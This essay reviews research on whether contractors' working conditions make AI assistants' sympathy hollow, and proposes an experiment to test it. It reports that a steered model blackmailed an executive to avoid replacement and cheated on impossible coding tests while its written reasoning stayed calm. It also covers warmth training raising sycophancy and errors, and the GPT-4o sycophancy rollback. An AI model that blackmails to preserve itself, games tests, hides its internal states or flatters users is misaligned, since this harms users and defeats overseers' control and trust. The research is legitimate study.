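Warm models' error rates were 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' on plain questions, and 11.9 points higher when the message also expressed sadness. When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. If the grieving man added that he would now have to pay his father's credit card debts himself, which is untrue in most cases, a warmer assistant would be more likely to agree with him and comfort him about the cost.

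Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and math, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but there was still an increase of 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

The most convincing check was to train two of the models on the same conversations but with cold, direct replies. Their errors changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the warm models' additional errors. A system prompt asking for warmth also raised errors, though less consistently than training did.

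The rewritten replies kept their content, so the models learned more than just tone from the change in tone. This makes it more plausible that a subtle quality of demonstrations could affect other behavior. But Ibrahim and colleagues changed every reply on purpose, and they changed the replies far more than a hard week changed the physicians' notes.

The experiment also favors instructions over fatigue as an explanation, since a request for warmth was enough to cause harm. Strained raters could push a model the same way if they do prefer intense validation, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict, but so could well-rested raters who had been told to reward warmth.

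### Emotion representations in Claude

The closest measurable thing to surface acting in a model is a mismatch between the emotion in its text and the emotion represented in its internal activity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied representations of emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

They began with 171 emotion words, from "blissful" to "worn out". For each one, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, under instructions never to name it. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity from the 50th token onward. If h̄ₑ is the average activity for emotion e, the vector for that emotion is

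vₑ = h̄ₑ − (average of h̄ over all 171 emotions).

They then removed the directions along which activity varied most in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varied between prompts. As the dose rose toward a dangerous amount, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

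Steering the model, which means adding a vector to its activity, changed its behavior. In one scenario, an AI assistant learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him 22% of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly toward it.

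Steering with "loving" is more relevant to sympathy. One user believed that his paintings predicted disasters. By default, the model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory, and added that his fear was worth addressing. When steered toward "loving", it called the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love made visible". Steering away from "loving" produced a blunter version of the default reply. In general, steering toward "loving", "happy" or "calm" increased flattery and agreement, and steering away from them increased harshness. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar trade-off by changing the training text rather than steering the model.

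Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the strength of the "loving" vector during the user's message with its strength just before the reply. It rose in all eight scenarios they used for this comparison, including those of a user who had lost his job, one who had a boring sales report to write, and one who had just learned that honey never spoils. The warmth seems to increase regardless of the message, but the replies still varied sensibly. A user who dismissed weeks of chest pain, for example, got a direct warning.

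The model also did not resemble a worker who had come to dread comforting people. When it chose between activities, emotional support for someone who is struggling scored 2,355 on a chess-style scale, and formatting spreadsheets scored 1,374. The usual formula for such ratings predicts that it would choose the emotional support more than 99% of the time. Training could have taught it this preference, but if so, the training did not pass on a contractor's reluctance.

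### What post-training raised and lowered

The structure of these emotion representations comes largely from pretraining, before a model sees any contractor's demonstrations. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the method on a version of Gemma 2 that had only been pretrained. As in Claude, the main dimension separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 for two small open models.

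Sofroniew and colleagues compared how active the vectors were just before each reply in the pretrained and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, made the vectors for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" more active, and those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate" less active. The changes were very similar for neutral and difficult questions, with a correlation of 0.90.

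"Weary" and "listless" rose in the finished model in response to a user who was cutting off his family to talk to the AI, but its reply fitted his needs better than the pretrained model's. It told him plainly that his isolation was a warning sign, whereas the pretrained model said it was honored by his trust and spoke of "our special connection". The replies suggest that the gloomier activity is not a trace of burned-out workers.

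Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that post-training moved the assistant away from both gushing enthusiasm and hostility. They compared the model only before and after all of post-training, and did not trace the shift to demonstrations, raters or anyone's working conditions. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behavior that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion, and that the model's internal representations of emotion help to cause. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

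### Emotions represented but not expressed

A model's text does not always reflect its internal activity. When the researchers steered the model toward "desperate" on the programming tasks, it cheated more, but its written reasoning could remain calm and methodical. Those calm transcripts gave no hint of the desperation, which was present only because the researchers had added it. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, but here the text was full of outbursts in capital letters.

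Ordinary sympathy showed no such gap. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, both the "sad" and "loving" vectors were active during the model's kind reply. This is limited evidence of sincerity, because the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is about to produce, so "loving" would probably be active whether or not the sympathy was sincere.

To look for hidden emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a character felt one emotion and showed another. In one, Cameron has lost a promotion he needed to pay medical bills, and calmly tells a colleague that the person who got it will do well. They used 15 emotions and generated 100 dialogues for each of the 210 pairings of a felt emotion with a different shown emotion.

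The resulting vectors, which the researchers call deflection vectors, were most active when someone brushed an emotion aside, for example by insisting they weren't angry when they had reason to be. When the researchers steered a grieving character toward deflected sadness, he answered, "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." The vectors did not seem to represent a concealed feeling. Steering with deflected anger barely affected blackmail, whereas real hidden anger would presumably have increased it.

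When users attacked the assistant, for example by calling it useless or threatening to have it shut down, the model usually replied calmly. The anger deflection vector was active during these replies, and the ordinary anger vector was not. When users described injustices, such as a scammer taking an old woman's savings, the model openly expressed a negative reaction and the deflection vector was inactive.

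This partly supports the argument by Marks and colleagues that a model might interpret constant cheerfulness under abuse as hidden frustration. The model does seem to represent anger as something the situation calls for and the assistant isn't showing. But this is information about the conversation that any reader could infer. The researchers also searched for a lasting emotional state behind the assistant's words, but their probe failed to give sensible results on ordinary text. Oddly, some of the deflection vectors were also active when users were simply being nice.

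Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, warns against training models to suppress emotional expression. The training might leave the representations in place and teach the model to mask them, and this habit could spread into other kinds of deception. The model itself would then be doing something like surface acting because of a display rule.

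### "Delve" and the raters' vocabulary

The best evidence that workers influence assistants at all comes from word choice. After chatbots became popular, "delve", "intricate", "realm" and similar words suddenly became much more common in scientific writing. Some commentators blamed preference training, suggesting that these words might be more common in the English of the African and Asian countries where companies often hire raters. Research has not confirmed that regional explanation.

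Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters prefer such words. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of a small Llama model, one only pretrained and one fully trained, and had each write the rest. "Underscore" appeared 4 times per million words in the pretrained model's text and 125 times in the fully trained model's. "Nuanced" rose proportionally more, from 0.6 to 51, but the 0.6 represents only one or two occurrences.

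The researchers then built 30 pairs of abstracts on the same subjects and of about the same length. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that the fully trained model favored, and the other had few. They left out "delve" and 20 other words that people might recognize as signs of AI. They recruited 400 participants from countries like those where companies hire raters, 90% of them in Africa, and paid them an average of $15 an hour. The participants chose the abstract with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time.

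Under the reward model's formula, this preference corresponds to a score difference of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.10. With the penalty λ set to 0.1, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of the wordier style by about 2.6, so a preference too slight for raters to notice in themselves could become obvious in an assistant.

The evidence for the preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave many of them. To confirm the result, they run a second analysis that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but its reported significance comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The standard error in that analysis works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a difference that chance could easily produce.

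Participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", the word with the steepest rise, and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. People may have learned to distrust "nuanced" as they did "delve", or raters may not have caused its rise. The two Llama versions also differ in their training on demonstrations, so some of the vocabulary could have come from demonstration writers.

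Juzek and Ward consider one explanation that involves working conditions, which is that people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. A rater with three minutes for two letters of condolence might treat "heartfelt" as such a sign. Their experiment was poorly suited to testing this, because they excluded 187 of the 400 participants, most of them for failing attention checks hidden in the text and some for answering too fast. Excluding them was sensible for measuring word preferences, but it removed the people who most resembled hurried raters. Juzek and Ward also acknowledge that they could not reproduce raters' working conditions, for ethical and practical reasons.

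### Individual habits

Models can also learn the habits of particular workers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets for testing language understanding, in which a few crowdworkers had written most of the examples. Models performed better when their input included the identity of the worker who wrote each example, and they could identify the most productive workers from their writing. Models often performed worse on examples by workers absent from the training data.

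A model can pick up one worker's manner, at least when that worker has written a large share of its training data. Modern assistants learn from far more people, so they are most likely to pick up habits that many workers share, such as favoring certain words.

None of this yet shows the effect of strain. A rater who likes the word "intricate" presumably likes it as much after a week's holiday as at the end of a sixty-hour week. Her vocabulary reflects her age, where she grew up and what she reads, and it would reach the model just the same if her employer doubled her pay. The same goes for a writer who always opens with condolences because her mother taught her to.

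Strain would have to show as a difference between a writer's work under bad conditions and the same writer's work under better ones. That makes it harder for a model to learn than a dialect, since a habit that comes and goes is a weaker pattern to copy. Constant strain would leave a steadier pattern, but it would also be harder to recognize. If a contractor was exhausted during every shift, the dataset contains only her tired writing, which looks like her normal style.

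## Other explanations and the experiments that would separate them

An assistant could send the grieving man a hollow letter even if every contractor who wrote its demonstrations had been rested and well paid. The developer may have prescribed stock sympathy, or users may have rewarded it. The model may have learned it from customer-service text, or the developer may have designed a character who talks that way. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each predicts something that the strain account does not.

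### Instructions that supply the phrases

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guide to its models' behavior, told the assistant to begin mental health discussions by acknowledging the user's feelings, and offered "I'm really sorry to hear that you've been feeling this way" as an example (OpenAI, 2025). The guide also gives approved replies to a user who thinks newscasters can read their thoughts, one who wants to starve, one who is considering suicide, and one who is ready to give up on all their friends. Each reply opens with "I'm sorry" or "I'm really sorry". A writer following these examples would open every reply to a distressed user the same way, whether or not the writer was tired.

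OpenAI also told the assistant to help the user feel heard rather than focus on "fixing" the problem. That is sensible advice for answering someone in despair, but a reply to the grieving man that followed it might never get to the phone call. In the same passage, OpenAI warned against unrealistic reassurance and against pretending to know what the user is going through, so warmth written to these instructions need not be empty.

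Companies that build products on a model can add their own rules. In one example from the 2025 guide, instructions for the fictional Acme Corp's customer service assistant forbid refunds, call for "empathetic language" when customers complain, and require the model to keep the empathy rule secret. OpenAI included the example to explain confidentiality, not to recommend the rule. Still, it is a display rule much like a call center's, and a model could follow it without being trained on a contractor's demonstration of sympathy for a customer denied a refund.

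If instructions cause hollow warmth, it should appear on the subjects a rule covers and change when the developer rewrites the rule, even if the same contractors keep working the same shifts. Under the strain account, writers with less time or rest should produce more generic letters than other writers following the same rule.

OpenAI may have set up a rough test of whether stock condolences come from style instructions or from writers' deadlines. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and left style to adapt to what people prefer. If stock condolences faded from later models while the vendors kept the same deadlines, instructions would look like the better explanation. But OpenAI is also exploring new training methods, which could affect the result.

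### Users who reward it

The clearest case of an assistant becoming too supportive involves users' ratings. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous", which is close to what people mean when they say an assistant's sympathy sounds hollow.

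The update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward for a reply is

r = (1 − w) r_primary + w r_user,

where w is the weight on user feedback. A practical letter to the grieving man scores 0.3 higher than a gushing one on the primary signal, and the gushing one scores 0.5 higher with users. The practical letter wins as long as w is below 0.375. Above that, training favors the gushing letter, although nobody's opinion of either letter has changed.

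OpenAI blamed the buttons only partly. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI wrote this early assessment within a week of the rollback.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, so it released the model. An experiment on hollow warmth would therefore have to score it directly, because user satisfaction is not evidence that it is absent.

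The excessive support began with one update, and OpenAI removed it by restoring the previous model. OpenAI's explanation doesn't involve anyone's working conditions, but the company wasn't investigating them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favor excessive validation, but this episode shows that it can also appear after a developer gives more weight to ordinary users' feedback.

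Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish their hypothesis from sycophancy, by which they mean agreeing with a belief the user has expressed. A rater's state could change what she rewards even when the user has expressed no belief. The grieving man expresses no opinion, so a model that had learned only to agree would have nothing to agree with. User ratings could still be the cause, because users can reward kind words as well as agreement.

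A developer could separate the two explanations by changing the weight on user feedback while keeping the paid comparisons the same. If users are responsible, hollow warmth should rise and fall with that weight. If strained raters are responsible, it should remain when the weight is zero and vary with the raters' working conditions. Comparing users' immediate ratings with later ones would also help. The man might give a stock letter a thumbs-up tonight and think less of it tomorrow, when he picks up the phone and still doesn't know how to begin. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which might capture that change of opinion.

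### Service language in pretraining text

An assistant may sound like customer service because it learned from customer service writing on the web. Web pages presumably contain many apologies for lost luggage and late deliveries, and a model may imitate them when it has to predict how a helpful professional talks to a stranger.

Marks and colleagues give examples of assistants borrowing from human characters. In one, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They also report that internal features associated with chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are commonly active while a model answers as an assistant. They expect that if developers did not shape emotional expression in later training, assistants would mostly imitate what is common in pretraining text, especially the expressions of earlier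 AI assistants.

Researchers can easily test this explanation by giving a purely pretrained model the man's message in the format of a conversation with an AI assistant. If the model already writes stock condolences about as often as the finished assistant does, demonstrations were not needed to produce them. If the strain account is right, the pretrained model should write fewer, and training on demonstrations should then cause an increase that depends on who wrote them. The pretraining text would have to date from before late 2022, because later web pages contain many replies from ChatGPT, which contractors had already helped to train.

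It would also be useful to relabel the speaker. If the same pretrained model wrote stock condolences as "Assistant" but asked about the brother as "Friend", the stock condolences would seem to come from the service role itself.

These explanations may overlap. People in call centers wrote many of the customer-service apologies on the web, often from scripts and probably in a hurry. If models learned hollow sympathy from those apologies, working conditions would still be part of the cause, but they would be the conditions at airlines and phone companies. A better contract for demonstration writers would not change text that is already on the web.

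### Characters designed to be warm

Some developers want a warm assistant and say so. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, Anthropic hopes for a character with "warmth and care for the humans it interacts with", along with curiosity, wit and directness. OpenAI's current Model Spec is less personal. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values, including care. In Newsroom America's summary, care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work, all of which a reply could do without sympathetic phrases.

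In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that OpenAI removed passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity from the spec. He thinks this was a mistake, since loving humanity is not a matter of style. He also thinks the change widens the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

If deliberate design explains the warmth, the two companies' models should increasingly differ in the ways their documents do, even if both companies buy demonstrations from the same vendors. If the strain account is right, models whose developers use the same strained workforce should share the same faults. However, the documents describe intentions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new guide. Anthropic also expects that parts of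 Claude's character will not match its constitution.

Anthropic's document is also unusual in addressing something like surface acting. The company is very uncertain whether Claude has anything like emotions, but if it does, Anthropic would rather Claude not hide them, even when they are unpleasant or seem out of keeping with the character the company hopes for. It does not want Claude to pretend to be happy or to have more equanimity than it does.

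Anthropic qualifies this because much of Claude's work is in professional settings, where a person would need a good reason to express their feelings. In those settings, Claude might keep minor reactions to itself unless someone asks. So the constitution discourages faking but keeps a mild version of the display rule that most office workers follow. This compromise is delicate because research on service workers links rules about hiding negative emotions to surface acting. The policy concerns whether expressions match internal states, so a model could be completely candid and still forget about the brother.

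Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also mention that a spoken voice may make a model seem more emotional regardless of what it was trained to say, and that users may read feelings into its replies. Using judges who see only the text and don't know who or what wrote it would largely avoid both problems.

### Why public datasets cannot settle the question

One could look for an answer in existing datasets. In 2023, four groups released demonstrations from very different kinds of writers, and anyone can train a model on them.

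| Dataset | Writers | Size | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | About 161,000 messages | 35 languages; volunteers wrote the users' messages too |
| Dolly | Employees of the software company Databricks | About 15,000 examples | Mostly short tasks such as summaries and factual questions |
| LIMA | Researchers, for about 200 answers | 1,000 examples | Most of the rest came from online forums and how-to articles |
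| No Robots | Paid contractors | 10,000 examples | Nearly half are requests to generate text |

If the model trained on No Robots wrote the most hollow letters, contractors' working conditions might be the reason. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, reply lengths, instructions and the kinds of people who took part. With only one dataset for each kind of writer, the comparison could not separate the effect of using contractors from the effects of No Robots' other features. Training on equal numbers of examples would remove the difference in dataset size but leave the others.

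The labels are also poor guides to the writers' actual working conditions. Databricks ran a contest with prizes for its employees, which may have rewarded speed. A volunteer can be exhausted after a day at another job, and a contractor may have had a generous deadline. None of the four datasets records how rested its writers were. Few of the prompts resemble the grieving man's, so a model trained on Dolly would answer him mostly from what it learned in pretraining.

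Agreement between the four models would also be hard to interpret. If they all wrote equally hollow letters, strain might have no effect, or two of the other differences might have canceled out its effect.

### Randomizing the writers' conditions

An experiment could avoid these problems by randomly assigning working conditions to people writing sympathetic replies, then training models on those replies. Parts of this experiment have precedents. Laux and colleagues varied instructions and pay for people labeling photographs, and Ibrahim and colleagues trained matching models on warm and cold versions of the same replies.

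Researchers could hire 520 people who already do this kind of work for one 30-hour week. Everyone would answer messages from the same pool, some from people in distress and some about ordinary matters such as spreadsheets. A separate coin toss would decide each of these for every writer:

- pace, with either 5 or 15 minutes for each reply;
- pay, at either $15 an hour, the median in the union survey, or $30;
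- script, with either the opening scene's style guide or a simple request to be as useful to the person as possible.

This creates eight combinations with about 65 writers in each. Each factor splits all 520 writers in half, so the same group provides three comparisons of 260 against 260. At an average of $22.50 an hour, their wages would total about $350,000.

A short deadline can make letters generic because writers don't have time to write better ones. To separate this from the effect of the writers' state, the researchers would compare letters from two days. On Thursday, the writers would work under their assigned time limits, and on Friday, everyone would get 15 minutes for each reply. If the hurried writers' letters improved immediately, they had only lacked time. If their letters were still generic, the cause would be a lasting effect of the earlier days, perhaps tiredness, boredom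 or a habit of using stock phrases. Short questionnaires on exhaustion and surface acting could help identify which.

One week can't produce burnout, and researchers should not try to produce it. They could instead follow writers whose employers are already changing their working conditions, though the results would be less certain without random assignment.

Reviewers would score the letters without knowing who wrote them or under what conditions. To turn the earlier crude test into a measurement, each reviewer could read a letter alongside four messages from different bereaved people and pick the one the letter answers. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The reviewer would then check the letter against a list of needs that bereavement counselors had drawn up for that person in advance. The contractor's condolences would fail both checks, but a letter would count as hollow if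 it offered sympathy and failed either one.

Blinding would be imperfect because reviewers could recognize a scripted letter by its formulaic opening. Asking them about fit instead of tone should reduce this problem. Some writers would also paste in a chatbot's answer, probably more often under the short deadline. The researchers could detect this by recording typing, with the writers' consent, but they should keep the pasted letters in the main comparison because removing them would exclude the most hurried writers. For the same reason, they would have to report how many writers quit under each condition.

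### How many letters it would take

Suppose 10% of letters are hollow under good conditions and 13% under bad ones. If all the letters were independent, the number needed for each condition would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.13 and p₂ = 0.10, n is about 1,800.

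Letters by the same writer are not independent, because some people use stock phrases whatever their working conditions. If each person contributes 20 letters and the correlation between two letters by one writer is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which raises the required sample to about 5,200 letters per condition, from about 260 writers. The required sample depends even more on the size of the effect.

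| Hollow letters, bad versus good conditions | Letters per condition, if independent | Letters per condition, 20 per writer | Writers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% versus 10% | 700 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 13% versus 10% | 1,800 | 5,200 | 260 |
| 11% versus 10% | 14,800 | 43,000 | 2,150 |

The traces of fatigue in the emergency physicians' notes were tiny, so the bottom row may be the realistic one. In that case, most universities could not run the experiment, though a company with tens of thousands of contractors could.

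Asking each writer for more letters helps only a little. With 100 letters each, the 13% case would still need about 196 writers per condition, and no number of letters could bring that below 180. A better way to reduce the number of writers is to have each person work under both conditions, in random order, so that lasting differences between writers cancel out. If the writers' habits were equally strong in both conditions, about 81 people writing 20 letters under each would be enough, compared with 520 across two separate groups. This design would work for pace if people recovered fully between conditions, but it would work badly for pay, because someone whose rate has just been halved is not in the same position as someone who never earned more.

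Reviewers' mistakes would raise the reported rates again. If reviewers caught 80% of the hollow letters and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, they would report 19.1% and 17.0% instead of 13% and 10%. Detecting that smaller gap takes about three times as many letters.

It would be especially useful to know whether a deadline does more harm when writers also have to follow a style guide. To find out, the researchers would have to estimate the deadline's effect separately for writers with and without the guide, then subtract one estimate from the other. Detecting a 3-point difference between the two effects would take about four times as many people as detecting a 3-point effect of the deadline overall.

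### Training the models

The letters could show that conditions change what people write. To find out whether a model learns the change, the researchers would fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on replies to the same prompts. Each writer would contribute the same number of replies, because hurried writers produce more and would otherwise have more influence.

The order of the examples and other random choices affect the result of training, so the researchers would repeat each run with several random seeds, the numbers that fix those choices. Ten runs on the same letters would show how much results vary by chance in training, but not whether another group of hurried writers would have had the same effect. To test that, it would be better to divide each side's 260 writers into ten groups of 26, balanced for pay and script, and train models on each group's replies.

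Even this design might miss a small effect. If the share of hollow letters had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across different groups' models, a comparison with ten groups on each side could reliably detect a gap of about 4 points, but not 3.

The researchers should also train some models on sets in which they deliberately make 30% of the letters hollow. If those models wrote no more hollow letters than the others, the method would be too insensitive for a finding of no effect from strain to mean much. The researchers would then give all the models the same preference training and check whether any differences remained.

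The results could separate most of the explanations. If the script changed the letters and the models but pace and pay did not, instructions would be the better explanation. If the pretrained model already wrote hollow letters and none of the conditions made a difference, the habit probably came from pretraining text. If the models became hollow only after the researchers added users' ratings to the reward, those ratings would be the cause. The strain explanation would hold only if writers who had been hurried all week wrote hollower letters on Friday and the models trained on their work gave hollower replies.

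A matching experiment could randomize the hours of raters and record their choices, which would test the rating route.

### What better conditions would change

If strain is the main cause, longer deadlines and proper breaks should make demonstrations fit their readers better, and the assistant might improve too. If the script is the cause, a contractor with twice the pay and time would still begin with the prescribed condolence. Better conditions could still help indirectly if they included the right to report rules that produce bad letters and to set them aside when a message calls for something else.

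Improving contractors' working conditions would help least if the habit came from users' ratings or the character the developer chose. The company would then have to change how much weight it gives thumbs-up ratings or rewrite its description of the assistant. If the habit came from pretraining text, careful demonstrations might train some of it away, so giving contractors more time could help even if a lack of time hadn't caused the habit. Under any of these explanations, raters with more time should catch more factual errors, such as the false claim about ginkgo.

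Arguing for better conditions on the grounds that they produce better assistants is risky. An experiment might find no effect, or developers might learn to filter out every trace of a writer's tiredness. Strained raters might even produce an assistant that users like more. None of this would make it fair to leave people unpaid while they wait for tasks, or to give them messages about suicide all morning with nobody to talk to afterward.
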